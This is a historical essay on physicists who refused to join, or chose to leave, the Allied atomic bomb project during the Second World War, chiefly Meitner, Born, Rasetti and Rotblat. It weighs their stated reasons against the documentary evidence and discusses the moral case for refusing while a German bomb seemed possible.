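# Refusing or abandoning atomic bomb work on grounds of conscience

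## What choices did a scientist with objections to the atomic bomb have?

During the Second World War, a small number of physicists refused for reasons of conscience to help build the atomic bomb. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project but left in December 1944, by his own account because he no longer saw a German threat. The project, which the United States led with Britain and Canada as partners, made the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Most of the people who knew the project's purpose stayed to the end. Some of them argued with their superiors about how the government should use the bomb, and two scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed it, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union.

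### Fission and the fear of a German bomb

The nucleus of an atom consists of positively charged protons and uncharged neutrons. Uranium, with 92 protons, was the heaviest element known in the 1930s. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, fired neutrons at uranium and found barium among the products. Barium has only 56 protons, so the uranium nucleus must have broken in two. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled from the Nazis to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out how much energy this released. The fragments weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass turns into energy by Einstein's formula E = mc². Since c, the speed of light, is a very large number, a tiny loss of mass yields a great deal of energy. Frisch named the process fission.

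*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a short history for the US Department of Energy, explains that fission also releases neutrons, usually two. If each neutron splits another nucleus, one fission leads to two, then four, then eight, in a chain reaction. After eighty doublings, which take about a millionth of a second in total, about 10²⁴ nuclei are splitting at once, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. A reactor holds the reaction steady, so that each fission causes on average one more, while a bomb lets the reaction keep growing.

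Natural uranium will not explode in this way because more than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the fast reaction that a bomb needs. Uranium-235 can, but it makes up only about 0.7 percent. The two are chemically identical and differ in weight by about one part in eighty, so separating them is very slow. Gosling reports that a single laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235. The other route to a bomb was plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. Both routes required huge factories, and for a while this made some good physicists doubt that a bomb was possible. In 1939 Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, saw "little likelihood" of a bomb.

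Others were less willing to count on that. Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin, physicists everywhere had read about it, and in September 1939 Germany invaded Poland. Many of the most worried were refugees from Nazi and Fascist rule. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard helped Einstein draft a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which warned that a chain reaction might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Einstein believed the German government was supporting the research. Szilard and his fellow Hungarians Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner thought Hitler would be ready to use such a weapon.

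The first convincing technical case for an atomic bomb came from two refugees at the University of Birmingham in Britain. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls (1940) estimated that a uranium "super-bomb" would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy life across the centre of a big city. If Germany had such a weapon, they wrote, the most effective reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". This argument for deterrence drew many scientists into the work. But Frisch and Peierls were already uneasy about Britain using the bomb, because its radiation would kill large numbers of civilians. They wrote that this "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country" (quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*).

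The fear of a German bomb turned out to be mistaken, though nobody in Britain or America could have known it in 1940. German scientists pursued fission research, but Gosling concludes that they were little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning. The Allies learned this only in 1944, from Alsos, the American intelligence mission that followed the armies into Europe to investigate German progress. Anyone who had joined only to forestall a German bomb, and who heard the news, therefore lost that reason before the American bomb was finished.

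The main events run as follows:

- December 1938: Hahn and Strassmann split uranium in Berlin.
- March 1940: Frisch and Peierls write their memorandum. That spring the British government sets up a group, code-named the MAUD Committee, to study whether a bomb is feasible, and in July 1941 the committee reports that it is.
- December 1942: Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction, and Roosevelt approves full-scale plants.
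- March 1943: scientists begin to arrive at Los Alamos.
- August 1943: Roosevelt and Winston Churchill sign the Quebec Agreement, which joins the British effort to the American one. Each government promises not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without the other's consent.
- 7 May 1945: Germany surrenders.
- 16 July 1945: the Los Alamos scientists explode a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert, in the test that Oppenheimer named Trinity.
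- 6 and 9 August 1945: American aircraft bomb Hiroshima, with a force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and then Nagasaki. Japan surrenders on 14 August.

The target changed well before Germany surrendered. On 7 August 1944, four months before Rotblat left the project, its head, General Leslie Groves, told the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, that a uranium bomb would be ready by 1 August 1945. Both men accepted that Germany might have surrendered by then, in which case the target would probably be Japan.

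### Who ran the project, and who knew what it was for

Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took charge of the project in September 1942 and controlled its money, priorities and pace. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, directed Los Alamos. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron in 1932, headed the British Mission, the scientists Britain sent to work on the American project. Only nineteen of them worked at Los Alamos.

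Scientists were a tiny part of the Manhattan Project's workforce. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report to show that employment peaked at 125,310 in the middle of 1944. Because people came and went all the time, Wellerstein estimates that a larger number, around 485,000, worked on the project up to August 1945. This estimate assumes that the project had to replace about 17 percent of its workers every month, and it may count someone who was hired twice as two people. Most of these people built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium, and at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium. Los Alamos accounted for a couple of thousand at most.

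Quitting was common on the building sites. A fifth of Hanford's construction workers left in an average month, and three resigned for every one dismissed. The personnel office recorded why they resigned: illness (26 percent), a move elsewhere (19), another job (14), poor working conditions (13), illness in the family (13), poor living conditions (7), military service (6) and wages (2). The list adds up to 100 percent and does not include objections to the bomb. Wellerstein notes that "a move elsewhere" could cover a lot of things, but the simpler explanation is that the builders did not know about the bomb.

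Groves deliberately limited what workers knew about the project. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he was the only person who knew all of it, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. Supervisors told workers only what they needed to know for their jobs and forbade them to discuss it with anyone else. In the museum's *Spotlight*, Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, recalls asking at his job interview what he would be working on and learning only that it was secret. Many employees learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

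Los Alamos was a partial exception. Groves first wanted to run it as a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform. Oppenheimer did not much mind, but several of the people he hoped to recruit did. Robert Bacher came only after promising to resign the moment the Army took over, and Isidor Rabi never moved there, serving as a consultant instead. Groves gave way for the time being, and the Army never militarised the laboratory. The dispute concerned working conditions, not the morality of the weapon, but it suggests that in early 1943, when Oppenheimer was struggling to assemble a staff, a physicist's threat to stay away or resign had some influence.

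Scientists at Los Alamos could talk fairly freely with one another. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Oppenheimer had settled the laboratory's rules by June 1943. He gave written material to anyone it would help to work better or keep secrets more easily. He also started a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's technical problems. Groves complained that people there discussed too much of the overall project, and the two men compromised by admitting scientific staff but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, although Los Alamos needed that information.

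A scientist with doubts could discuss them with colleagues at the laboratory but could hardly consult a friend in another city, let alone a clergyman or a newspaper. From December 1943 censors read all private mail, and security officers listened in on some long-distance calls. Until the autumn of 1944 residents could leave the immediate area only in an emergency.

*WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) cites the project's official history, which records that Army security officers investigated over 1,500 leaks of secret information, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, officers investigated Protestant ministers in the South who had been preaching about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible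 college in Chicago. An employee who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. The official historians thought that patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front had done more than fear of the law to keep people quiet. They were writing for the Army about its own work, but their explanation is plausible for a country at war.

Secrecy limited who could object on grounds of conscience, because a person first had to know that someone was building an atomic bomb. Those who knew were officials and senior scientists, most of them at Los Alamos, in the university laboratories at Chicago, Columbia and Berkeley, or on the British side. At most a few thousand of the roughly half a million people involved could therefore have objected.

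### Five courses of action

For those who did know, there were five things to do about an objection, apart from swallowing it.

*Refusal* means declining to join a project, which requires a person to learn or guess what the work is for before agreeing to do it. Meitner could do this because she understood fission as well as anyone, and the museum's *List of European Refugees* notes that she turned down a position at Los Alamos. A typist or machinist at Oak Ridge could not have worked out the project's purpose before taking the job.

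*Withdrawal* means leaving a project after working on it. The person gives up a job, colleagues and any further say in the outcome, and leaves with secrets that the authorities will worry about. In a *silent withdrawal* the person does not tell colleagues or the public the real reason, and in a *public withdrawal* the person states it openly. Wartime secrecy strongly discouraged public withdrawal, since explaining why one had left a bomb project would have disclosed that it existed. People also withdrew for reasons unrelated to conscience. The physicist Gregory Breit, who led the early calculations on how a bomb would explode, quit in May 1942 because he thought his colleagues were careless about security. Oppenheimer took over his work.

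*Arguing from inside* means staying on a project and pressing its leaders to change their plans through memoranda, meetings or petitions. The person has to keep helping to build the weapon while arguing, and perhaps after losing the argument. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck did this when it urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area before using it on Japan.

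*Leaking* means passing secret information to a foreign state or the public without permission. It requires a person to break the law, deceive colleagues and trust the recipients to use the information well. Most of the 1,500 wartime cases of leakage involved careless remarks rather than protest. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British Mission, and Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, each deliberately gave details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Neither knew about the other.

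*Sabotage* means deliberately slowing or spoiling a project while appearing to work on it. A saboteur has to lie to colleagues daily and be skilled enough to make the damage look accidental. The project had plenty of genuine faults that could hide sabotage. In September 1944, for example, the first large reactor at Hanford lost power within hours of starting up and then shut down. Its operators were baffled until they traced the trouble to xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons. An investigator could easily suspect sabotage where there was none or miss real sabotage, so the figure of 200 suspected cases is a poor guide to how much took place.

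A person could combine these courses, for instance by arguing first and leaving if the argument failed. The courses carry different risks. People who leak or sabotage for reasons of conscience hope to delay a weapon, stop it, or keep one government from being the only one to own it. They act in secret on their own judgement, which may be wrong, and they often cannot undo the result. Nobody can take back a bomb design given to a foreign government, and a sabotaged part may kill the technician who handles it. A person who leaves withdraws only their own labour and, if they speak up, gives their reasons. The risk of harm seems much smaller, but so does the chance of changing anything. Whether leaving can achieve what leakers and saboteurs hope for depends largely on how easily the project can replace the person and whether anyone learns why they left.

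## Who refused to join, and why?

Very few people refused outright to join the bomb project, and much of what writers repeat about them comes from later tributes rather than documents of the time. The best known is Lise Meitner, who with her nephew Otto Frisch had explained fission.

### Lise Meitner

At Christmas 1938 Meitner, then 60, was staying with friends in western Sweden when she heard from Hahn about the barium. Frisch was visiting, and they puzzled over it on a walk in the snow. They pictured the uranium nucleus as a drop of liquid that stretches until it splits in two. In a recollection reprinted in the science review Inference, Frisch credits his aunt with finding the source of the energy. She remembered a formula for the masses of nuclei and worked out that the missing mass was about a fifth of a proton's. That was just enough to supply the 200 million electronvolts with which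 the halves would fly apart, whereas an atom in a chemical reaction releases only a few.

Meitner had escaped from Germany only five months earlier. When Germany annexed her native Austria in March 1938, she became a Jew under Nazi law, although she had converted to Protestantism as a young woman. Two Dutch physicists helped her cross into the Netherlands without a proper exit visa, and she went on to Stockholm. Goldstein (2000), in *A Review Essay* on Patricia Rife's biography of Meitner, describes her isolation there. Manne Siegbahn, who ran the institute that took her in, had little interest in her work and gave her poor equipment and no assistants. By the middle of the war she was far from the leading edge of nuclear physics. By refusing to join the British group, she gave up a chance to return to it and to work alongside her nephew.

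The evidence that Meitner refused comes from one biography. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History and the National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* both quote her as saying "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!", but neither gives a source. Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes* cites page 305 of Ruth Lewin Sime's *Lise Meitner: A Life in Physics* (1996). Sime's source for the invitation was *Lise Meitner 1878-1968*, a memoir that Frisch published in 1970, two years after his aunt's death. Frisch was well placed to know, since he went to Los Alamos with the British group, but he was writing more than 25 years later. A family recollection of that age is decent evidence that someone asked her and that she refused, but weaker evidence for her exact words.

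The National Park Service dates Meitner's invitation to 1942 and Today in Science History dates it to 1943. The later date is much more likely. Britain did not agree to send scientists to the American sites until the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, so in 1942 there was no British party for Meitner to join. The Los Alamos laboratory did not exist then either, and the Centre for Scientific Archives says Frisch moved there in 1943. In some popular versions, Einstein or President Roosevelt invited her. Einstein did not work on the project, and neither man appears in the accounts that follow Sime, which do not name the person who made the offer.

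Goldstein writes as if nobody ever invited Meitner. He says she was unaware of the bomb project and would surely have declined if asked. He does not discuss Frisch's memoir, though, so this looks more like an omission than evidence against the invitation. The safest conclusion is that somebody asked Meitner to join the British scientists going to America, probably in the second half of 1943, and that she declined.

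Meitner's reasons are harder to establish. Sime, quoted in *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb* (Watkins, 2011), wrote that the refusal "rose from a deep revulsion". Meitner was not a pacifist. In the First World War she nursed and X-rayed wounded soldiers for the Austrian army, and she complained to Hahn that Einstein's pacifism was out of touch. But she had seen what weapons do to people, and she later told a friend of the "inner fright" she felt when others regarded human deaths as a success.

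Lise Meitner did not blame physicists for Hiroshima. In a radio interview a few days after the bombing, she said she hoped the bomb would help to finish the war, and in 1946 she told the *Saturday Evening Post* that scientists were not to blame for what "war technicians" had done with their discoveries. Her refusal seems to have been a decision about her own conduct, and it did not commit her to condemning the people who had gone to Los Alamos, including her nephew.

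She judged the scientists who had stayed in Germany much more harshly. In June 1945, after learning about the concentration camps, she wrote to Hahn that he and his colleagues had all "worked for Nazi Germany, and never even attempted passive resistance". She wrote that they had occasionally helped an oppressed person to ease their own consciences, but had let the regime murder millions of innocent people without protest. She thought somebody should force Werner Heisenberg, who had directed German fission research, to look at the camps. Hahn never received the letter.

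The letter is only indirect evidence about Meitner's own refusal, because she was angry that people who served the regime had stayed silent, whatever they worked on. She held herself to the same standard and came to think she had been wrong to stay in Berlin until 1938, since her research had lent the government respectability. Someone who believes that will probably not regard weapons work as purely technical, but Meitner does not seem to have stated the connection.

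### Max Born

Max Born, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, explained his refusal more fully. He fled Germany in 1933 because the Nazis classed him as Jewish, and became a professor at Edinburgh in 1936. According to Watkins, he refused efforts to recruit him for the British bomb project because he was against "war work of this character that seemed so horrible". He considered the Nazi regime the greatest evil in human history and accepted that only force could bring it down. But he thought it "absurd and detestable" to try to break Hitler by killing ordinary people and destroying their homes, an objection that applies to bombing cities with conventional explosives as well as atomic ones.

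Watkins, a political scientist and former president of the organisation Science for Peace, wrote his article as a tribute and does not date Born's statements. Born used the past tense about the regime, so he was probably looking back after the war, when he knew what the bomb had done. Watkins also writes that Born had always believed a real scientist would not do "base deeds", but the "always" is doubtful. According to biographical material at the University of St Andrews, Born spent much of the First World War in the German army's office for testing ordnance. In 1915 he wrote to a friend that Germany's cause was good, and he later counted those years among the best of his life. Either he changed his mind about military research between the wars, or he had only ever objected to weapons for use against civilians.

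When the British bomb team asked Klaus Fuchs to join, Born advised him, too, to refuse. Fuchs was a young German communist who worked with Born at Edinburgh. The British had interned him in 1940, shipped him to Canada and released him in January 1941, as a fellow internee recalls in the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*. Fuchs joined the team anyway and became a Soviet spy. Born knew that Fuchs was a communist but not that he was a spy, and assumed that Fuchs had ignored his advice because he hated Hitler.

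Rudolf Peierls, who hired Fuchs, told an investigator in February 1950 that he had not known Fuchs well "until Born recommended him", according to Coldspur, a blog that draws on MI5 files. If that is true, Born helped Fuchs get the job he had warned him against. But Peierls had a motive to play down their friendship, because Fuchs was about to stand trial. According to an MI5 report from the previous November, Peierls had suggested a place at Birmingham to Fuchs at a conference before the war. It is also quite possible that Born recommended Fuchs as a talented colleague while privately telling him not to go.

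After the war, Born proposed a code of ethics for scientists like the one doctors have. The secretary of the Royal Society replied that the society dealt with natural knowledge, not morals. Born held up one of his students, Helen Smith, as an example because she gave up physics for law when she heard about Hiroshima. He wished scientists would follow her and "refuse all work connected with mass destruction". Yet he did not want limits on research itself, and asked how Meitner could have foreseen where fission would lead.

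### Franco Rasetti

Franco Rasetti was Fermi's closest collaborator in Rome. In October 1934 their group discovered that neutrons cause nuclear reactions far more readily once water or paraffin has slowed them. Reactors depend on this effect, which the group patented. In 1939, with war approaching and racial laws in force, Rasetti left Italy for Laval University in Quebec, where he founded the physics department.

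The fullest account of Rasetti's refusal is uniaktuell's *A nuclear explosion in the soul*, by Saverio Braccini, a physicist at Bern and co-author of a biography of Rasetti. In September 1942 Rasetti was offered a leading position in a secret project, with ideal working conditions and a very good salary. A few days later, in an office at the University of Montreal, he ended a long discussion by saying "My answer is NO and it is final!" The project was probably the Montreal Laboratory, which, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the Manhattan Project*, Britain and Canada were setting up that year at the city's two universities. If so, Rasetti turned down the British-Canadian effort a year before it merged with the American one.

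Rasetti told his old colleagues from Rome that he objected to using nuclear research for war. Larkin Kerwin, a graduate student of his at Laval, said Rasetti was not a pacifist in the usual sense but thought war was stupid "and did not wish to be involved with stupid things". Hiroshima disgusted him. According to a campus article from Université Laval (2000), he told the department, "Physics has sold its soul to the devil!" Soon afterwards he wrote that he was thinking of giving up physics for geology and biology.

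Conscience may not have been Rasetti's only reason for refusing. Le Tourneux's *Rasetti à Laval* describes a born naturalist who was very happy in Quebec and was already hunting trilobites (extinct sea creatures that survive as fossils) in the Rockies in July 1941. It does not mention the refusal. These interests gave him reasons to avoid a secret laboratory even if he had no moral objection to it. But Braccini reports that Rasetti also dropped all his research on neutrons at once, while he went on teaching physics at Laval until 1947. A wish to keep clear of the bomb, rather than to stay near the fossils, explains why he dropped that research.

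Right after the war, Rasetti thanked God that he had managed to have nothing to do with the latest uses of physics. Yet Braccini writes that Rasetti could not forgive himself for the destruction to which his earlier work had led. In 1973, in a psychiatric hospital in Florence, he was still crying out about the bomb. He said he had never regretted refusing, but he thought it would have been better never to have started the experiments in Rome.

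### Isidor Rabi and Leon Katz

Isidor Rabi is sometimes praised alongside these three, but his case is different. Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, says that Oppenheimer offered to make him associate director of Los Alamos. Rabi was already an associate director of MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar, and he chose to stay there. "We could lose it with insufficient radar," he said of the war. His wife did not want to move, and the couple thought Los Alamos would be bad for their children.

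Rabi also had a moral objection. He had hated bombing since he saw photographs of a Japanese raid on a suburb of Shanghai, because a bomb "falls on the just and the unjust". But he admitted that he had minded less when the victims were Germans, "because they were Nazis", and that his own radar work had helped bombers to attack German cities. He cannot count as having refused the atomic bomb project, since he helped it as a visiting consultant at Los Alamos. He also accepted the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a way to end the war quickly. He was firmer in 1949, when he and Fermi advised the American government that the far more powerful hydrogen bomb was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

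Only Watkins reports that Leon Katz, a Canadian physicist, refused an offer to work on the bomb. Katz finished his doctorate in California in 1942 and then worked for Westinghouse in Pittsburgh, where he made the US Navy's large guns more accurate. Watkins writes that Katz thought the United States should never have dropped the bomb on Japan, but gives no date for the offer and no reference. The story may well be true, but Watkins doesn't say why Katz refused, and Katz's work on naval guns shows that he did not object to weapons in general.

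### How the reasons differ

Born and Rasetti would have disagreed about other kinds of war work. Born would probably have found radar for detecting enemy bombers acceptable, since it spares civilians instead of killing them. Rasetti would have rejected it because he wanted no part in war at all. Meitner's refusal did not depend on a general rule like theirs, if Sime is right to call it revulsion.

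Born and Meitner shared a view of what science is for. In a 1953 lecture, Meitner said that science makes people "reach selflessly for truth and objectivity". Born thought that a true scientist could not do base things. Both distinguished finding out how nature works from using the results to build a weapon. They refused to build the weapon, but neither concluded that physicists should not have studied the nucleus. Rasetti was less sure that this distinction would hold, although he also said that it was impossible to stop research.

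All three understood what the work was for. Rasetti was offered a place in a secret project, and Braccini writes that the offer did not surprise him. But they could not have known how far the Germans had got, or that the bombs would fall on Japan. In 1942 and 1943 they were declining to help build a weapon against Hitler, which was much harder to justify to friends than opposing the bombing of Hiroshima would have been.

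None of the refusers lost a job for refusing. Born kept his chair at Edinburgh until he retired in 1953, Rabi won the Nobel Prize in 1944 while working on radar, and Katz had a job at Westinghouse. Rasetti ran some risk, because Canada was at war with Italy and he was an enemy alien, but Vatican diplomats vouched for him throughout the war. Braccini thinks Rasetti knowingly gave up power and fame. Meitner stayed in a laboratory where she could do little. These were real losses, but they are easier to bear with a salary and a laboratory.

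### Refusing while Germany might be building a bomb

Many of the scientists who joined could have argued that refusal was a luxury, because the Allies needed a bomb if Germany was making one, and those who refused kept a clear conscience while their colleagues protected them. Lamperti thinks the world would have been better off if the Allies had never built the bomb, but concedes that one can say so "only with hindsight". He does not see how anyone could have defended a decision not to build it in 1940 or 1941, when a German project seemed likely to be well under way. Even Einstein, a pacifist for most of his life, urged the American government to start work. Joseph Rotblat, who later left the project, never claimed that he had been wrong to fear Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, written forty years afterwards, he admitted that he was not an absolute pacifist and might do the same again.

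The refusers could not have known that Germany would never build a bomb, so Watkins's reply that events proved them right fails. According to German History in Documents and Images, German physicists told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, in June 1942 that they would need at least three to five years to make a bomb with the resources they had, and the attempt to build one ended then. Rasetti refused three months later and Meitner probably a year after that. The danger they seemed to be ignoring had largely passed, but from their point of view this was luck, and the Allies still feared a German bomb until Alsos reported in 1944.

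Born's reply is better because it does not depend on German progress. Frisch and Peierls had wanted a British bomb as a counter-threat. A government that makes such a threat must be prepared to carry it out, which would have meant killing the people of a German city. If it is wrong to kill ordinary Germans to defeat Hitler, it is still wrong when Hitler has the same weapon. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must accept a terrible possibility, that Hitler might have had a bomb and nobody could have answered with another. Born does not address that possibility in any of the remarks Watkins quotes.

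Rabi argued more practically that the bomb was unlikely to succeed, while radar was already helping to win the war. Before he moved to Los Alamos, Robert Bacher reported that many people at the radar laboratory thought it crazy to lose staff to "this fool's project". People could argue this from what they knew in 1943. But the argument only justifies refusal for someone doing other war work, and if every physicist had followed Rabi, the Allies would have had no bomb project to guard against a German bomb.

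The objection is therefore strong against a general policy of refusing, at least given what people knew in 1940 and 1941, but less so against particular people. By the time Rasetti refused in Quebec and Meitner in Stockholm, the British and American governments were both committed, and the outcome did not depend on either physicist. That is a weak defence on its own, since the thought that others will do the work can excuse joining as easily as staying out.

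### The Quaker assistant in Liverpool

Britain let some people stay out of war work even when the danger was greatest, but one of them ended up working on the bomb without knowing it. Early in the war Rotblat, then at the University of Liverpool, took James Chadwick a plan for research on whether an atomic bomb was feasible. A few days later Chadwick told him to go ahead and gave him two young assistants. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) recalled that one of them was a Quaker who had refused to do war work. The authorities had therefore sent him to the university for academic duties, and Chadwick then assigned him to the bomb research.

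Rotblat's assistant had already openly refused all war work, yet he spent his days helping to find out whether the bomb would work. Rotblat could not tell him what the research was for, and had "qualms of conscience about using him in such an unethical way". Unlike the assistant, Meitner, Born and Rasetti understood what the work was for and so could refuse it. The story depends on Rotblat's memory after more than forty years, but it reflects badly on him, which makes it easier to believe.

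## Why did Joseph Rotblat leave Los Alamos?

Joseph Rotblat said he left Los Alamos because Germany had no bomb project, and he had worked on the bomb only because he feared Germany would build one. That is probably why he asked to go. But nearly all the evidence comes from Rotblat himself, beginning with an essay he published forty years later. His biographer, Andrew Brown, has argued that the British also had reasons to want him off the project.

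### How he came to work on the bomb

In early 1939 Rotblat was a 30-year-old physicist at the Radiological Laboratory in Warsaw. When he learned about fission, he reasoned that a splitting uranium nucleus should release more neutrons than it absorbs, and he confirmed this by experiment within a week. Finney (2007) explains in *Joseph Rotblat* that, by luck, Rotblat was already working with uranium. He had used gold for many of his measurements but had to return it to the vaults of the Bank of Poland every evening, so he had switched to another heavy metal to save himself the trips.

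Surplus neutrons make a chain reaction possible, and Rotblat saw almost at once that a fast enough one would make a bomb. "My first reflex was to put the whole thing out of my mind," he wrote in 1985, as quoted in The Independent. He compared himself to someone ignoring the first symptoms of a fatal disease. He feared that somebody would build such a weapon, but it did not occur to him that he might do so himself.

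That April he moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, whose department was building a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles. He meant to stay for a year and then build one in Poland. His wife, Tola, remained in Warsaw because he could not afford to support her in England. He kept worrying about the bomb, he told the historian Martin Sherwin in October 1989 (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). An article in a German scientific journal had mentioned military uses of fission, so he knew that somebody in Germany had had the idea too.

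In August, after a fellowship had improved his income, Rotblat went back to Poland to fetch Tola. According to *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025), she was recovering from acute appendicitis and her doctors advised against the journey. During the visit, Rotblat showed his rough calculations to his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, who could find nothing wrong with them. Rotblat then asked whether he ought to work on an atomic bomb. Wertenstein told him it was a matter for his own conscience, but added that he himself would not do it.

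Wertenstein had, in effect, refused to work on the bomb before anyone offered him a job. He stayed in Poland, later escaped to Budapest, and died there when Soviet shells hit the city. Fifty years after their conversation, Rotblat thought it had been unfair to ask another person to share the decision. He also traced his idea of a scientist's responsibility partly to Wertenstein, although he had not followed Wertenstein's example.

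Rotblat returned to Liverpool alone, on one of the last trains through Germany, and the war began about two days later. He never saw Tola again. Germany overran Poland so quickly that he could not see what would stop Hitler elsewhere, and he put his scruples aside. By then he had worked out a justification, which Miller (2005) quotes from the 1985 essay: the only way to stop the Germans from using an atomic bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate with it. He did not imagine that his own side would ever drop it, "not even against the Germans".

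Frisch and Peierls proposed a similar counter-threat a few months later. Rotblat's version could work only if the Germans believed in a retaliation that he did not want anyone to carry out. It also required the government that owned the bomb to share his view of what it was for, and as a physicist in Liverpool he had no say in that. This weakness did not trouble him until he reached Los Alamos.

In late November 1939, Rotblat took his plan for bomb research to Chadwick and argued that an effective bomb would need a chain reaction carried by fast neutrons. According to Finney, Chadwick responded so little that Rotblat left discouraged. But on 5 December Chadwick wrote to a senior government scientist about the feasibility of a bomb and mentioned "a Polish research man who is very quick". The letter confirms that Rotblat was in the British work from the start. Rotblat told Sherwin that he had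 initiated this work and therefore felt more responsible for the bomb than colleagues who joined later. Finney thinks it is unclear whether Rotblat gave Chadwick the idea or Chadwick already had it.

By late 1943 Chadwick's team was preparing to go to America. Rotblat told Sherwin that a policeman came to his lodgings to process an application for British citizenship that he had never made. Chadwick explained that the Americans would accept only British subjects. Rotblat refused to change nationality because he intended to go home after the war, and the others sailed without him. Chadwick then persuaded Groves to make an exception. Rotblat went to Los Alamos as a Polish citizen and took all his belongings so that he could travel straight on to Poland afterwards.

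### The departure as he told it

Rotblat joined the group that ran the Los Alamos cyclotron and measured the gamma rays that accompany fission. He also attended the coordinating council, where section heads reported their progress, so he could see better than most how far the laboratory was from finishing a bomb.

Rotblat at first lived with the Chadwicks, and Groves often came to dinner when he visited. Rotblat wrote in the 1985 essay that one evening in March 1944, Groves remarked that "the real purpose in making the bomb was to subdue the Soviets". Rotblat had thought he was helping to prevent a Nazi victory. He had no illusions about Stalin, whose pact with Hitler had opened the way for the invasion of Poland. But thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front while the Allies prepared to land in France, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally.

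Rotblat's conversations with Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who was advising the laboratory, added to his unease. Bohr used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to listen to the BBC on Rotblat's radio. Sometimes he stayed to talk about a nuclear arms race between East and West, which he expected and dreaded. Rotblat told Sherwin that he had never considered the bomb in those terms before and had thought only about stopping Hitler.

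The scale of the American effort also made him doubt that Germany could build the bomb first. The laboratory was still struggling with implosion, the technique of compressing plutonium with explosives to detonate it. If the United States needed this long with its factories untouched by war, Germany, fighting on several fronts, was unlikely to be quicker. Martin Underwood's biography, *Joseph Rotblat*, quotes a 1998 interview in which Rotblat said he had seen this from the start of his time at Los Alamos. He carried on, unhappily, because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut.

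Chadwick had moved to Washington in the summer of 1944 to run the British Mission from there. Rotblat told Sherwin that Chadwick came back to visit in October and said that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat decided to leave. Chadwick disagreed with his reasons and was unhappy about the trouble it would cause with the Americans, but he eventually agreed to help. He told Rotblat that Captain Peer de Silva, the head of security at Los Alamos, would have to approve his release.

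De Silva showed Chadwick a thick file that made Rotblat out to be a spy. According to the file, he had arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to return to England, fly to the part of Poland that the Red Army held, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat admitted that this contained "a grain of truth", because he had been visiting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against security rules. In 1989 he described her as a young woman in distress whom he was trying to help. The agents had invented and dated conversations, and Rotblat could show that he had been somewhere else on those dates. Rotblat wrote that De Silva was embarrassed and conceded that the file was worthless.

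De Silva nevertheless insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. A writer who had exchanged e-mails with Rotblat reported in a November 2005 tribute in The New York Review of Books that security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. His friends gave him a farewell party without hearing the real reason, and he said goodbye to Oppenheimer without discussing it. By Rotblat's own account, the Army imposed this silence on him.

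Rotblat spent a few days with the Chadwicks in Washington and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He had packed all his documents, including research notes and letters, in a box, which Chadwick helped him put on the train to New York. When he arrived a few hours later, the box was gone, and he wrote that nobody ever found it.

### How far other evidence supports him

Rotblat published none of this until 1985, when his essay appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He told Sherwin that he had long been reluctant to talk about it and agreed only when the physicist John Holdren, who was on the magazine's board, made the article a condition of doing him a favour. It is therefore unlikely that he wrote it to improve his reputation. But by then Groves, Chadwick and Bohr had died and could not confirm or correct their parts in the story. The later interviews and e-mails agree with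 the essay on most points, but they offer limited corroboration because they all come from Rotblat after he had written it.

Rotblat warned at the start of the essay that he had left out personal elements, adding that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant". The warning covers his whole history with the bomb, and he doesn't say that any particular personal matter influenced his departure. But because of the warning, the essay can't be assumed to be a full statement of his motives.

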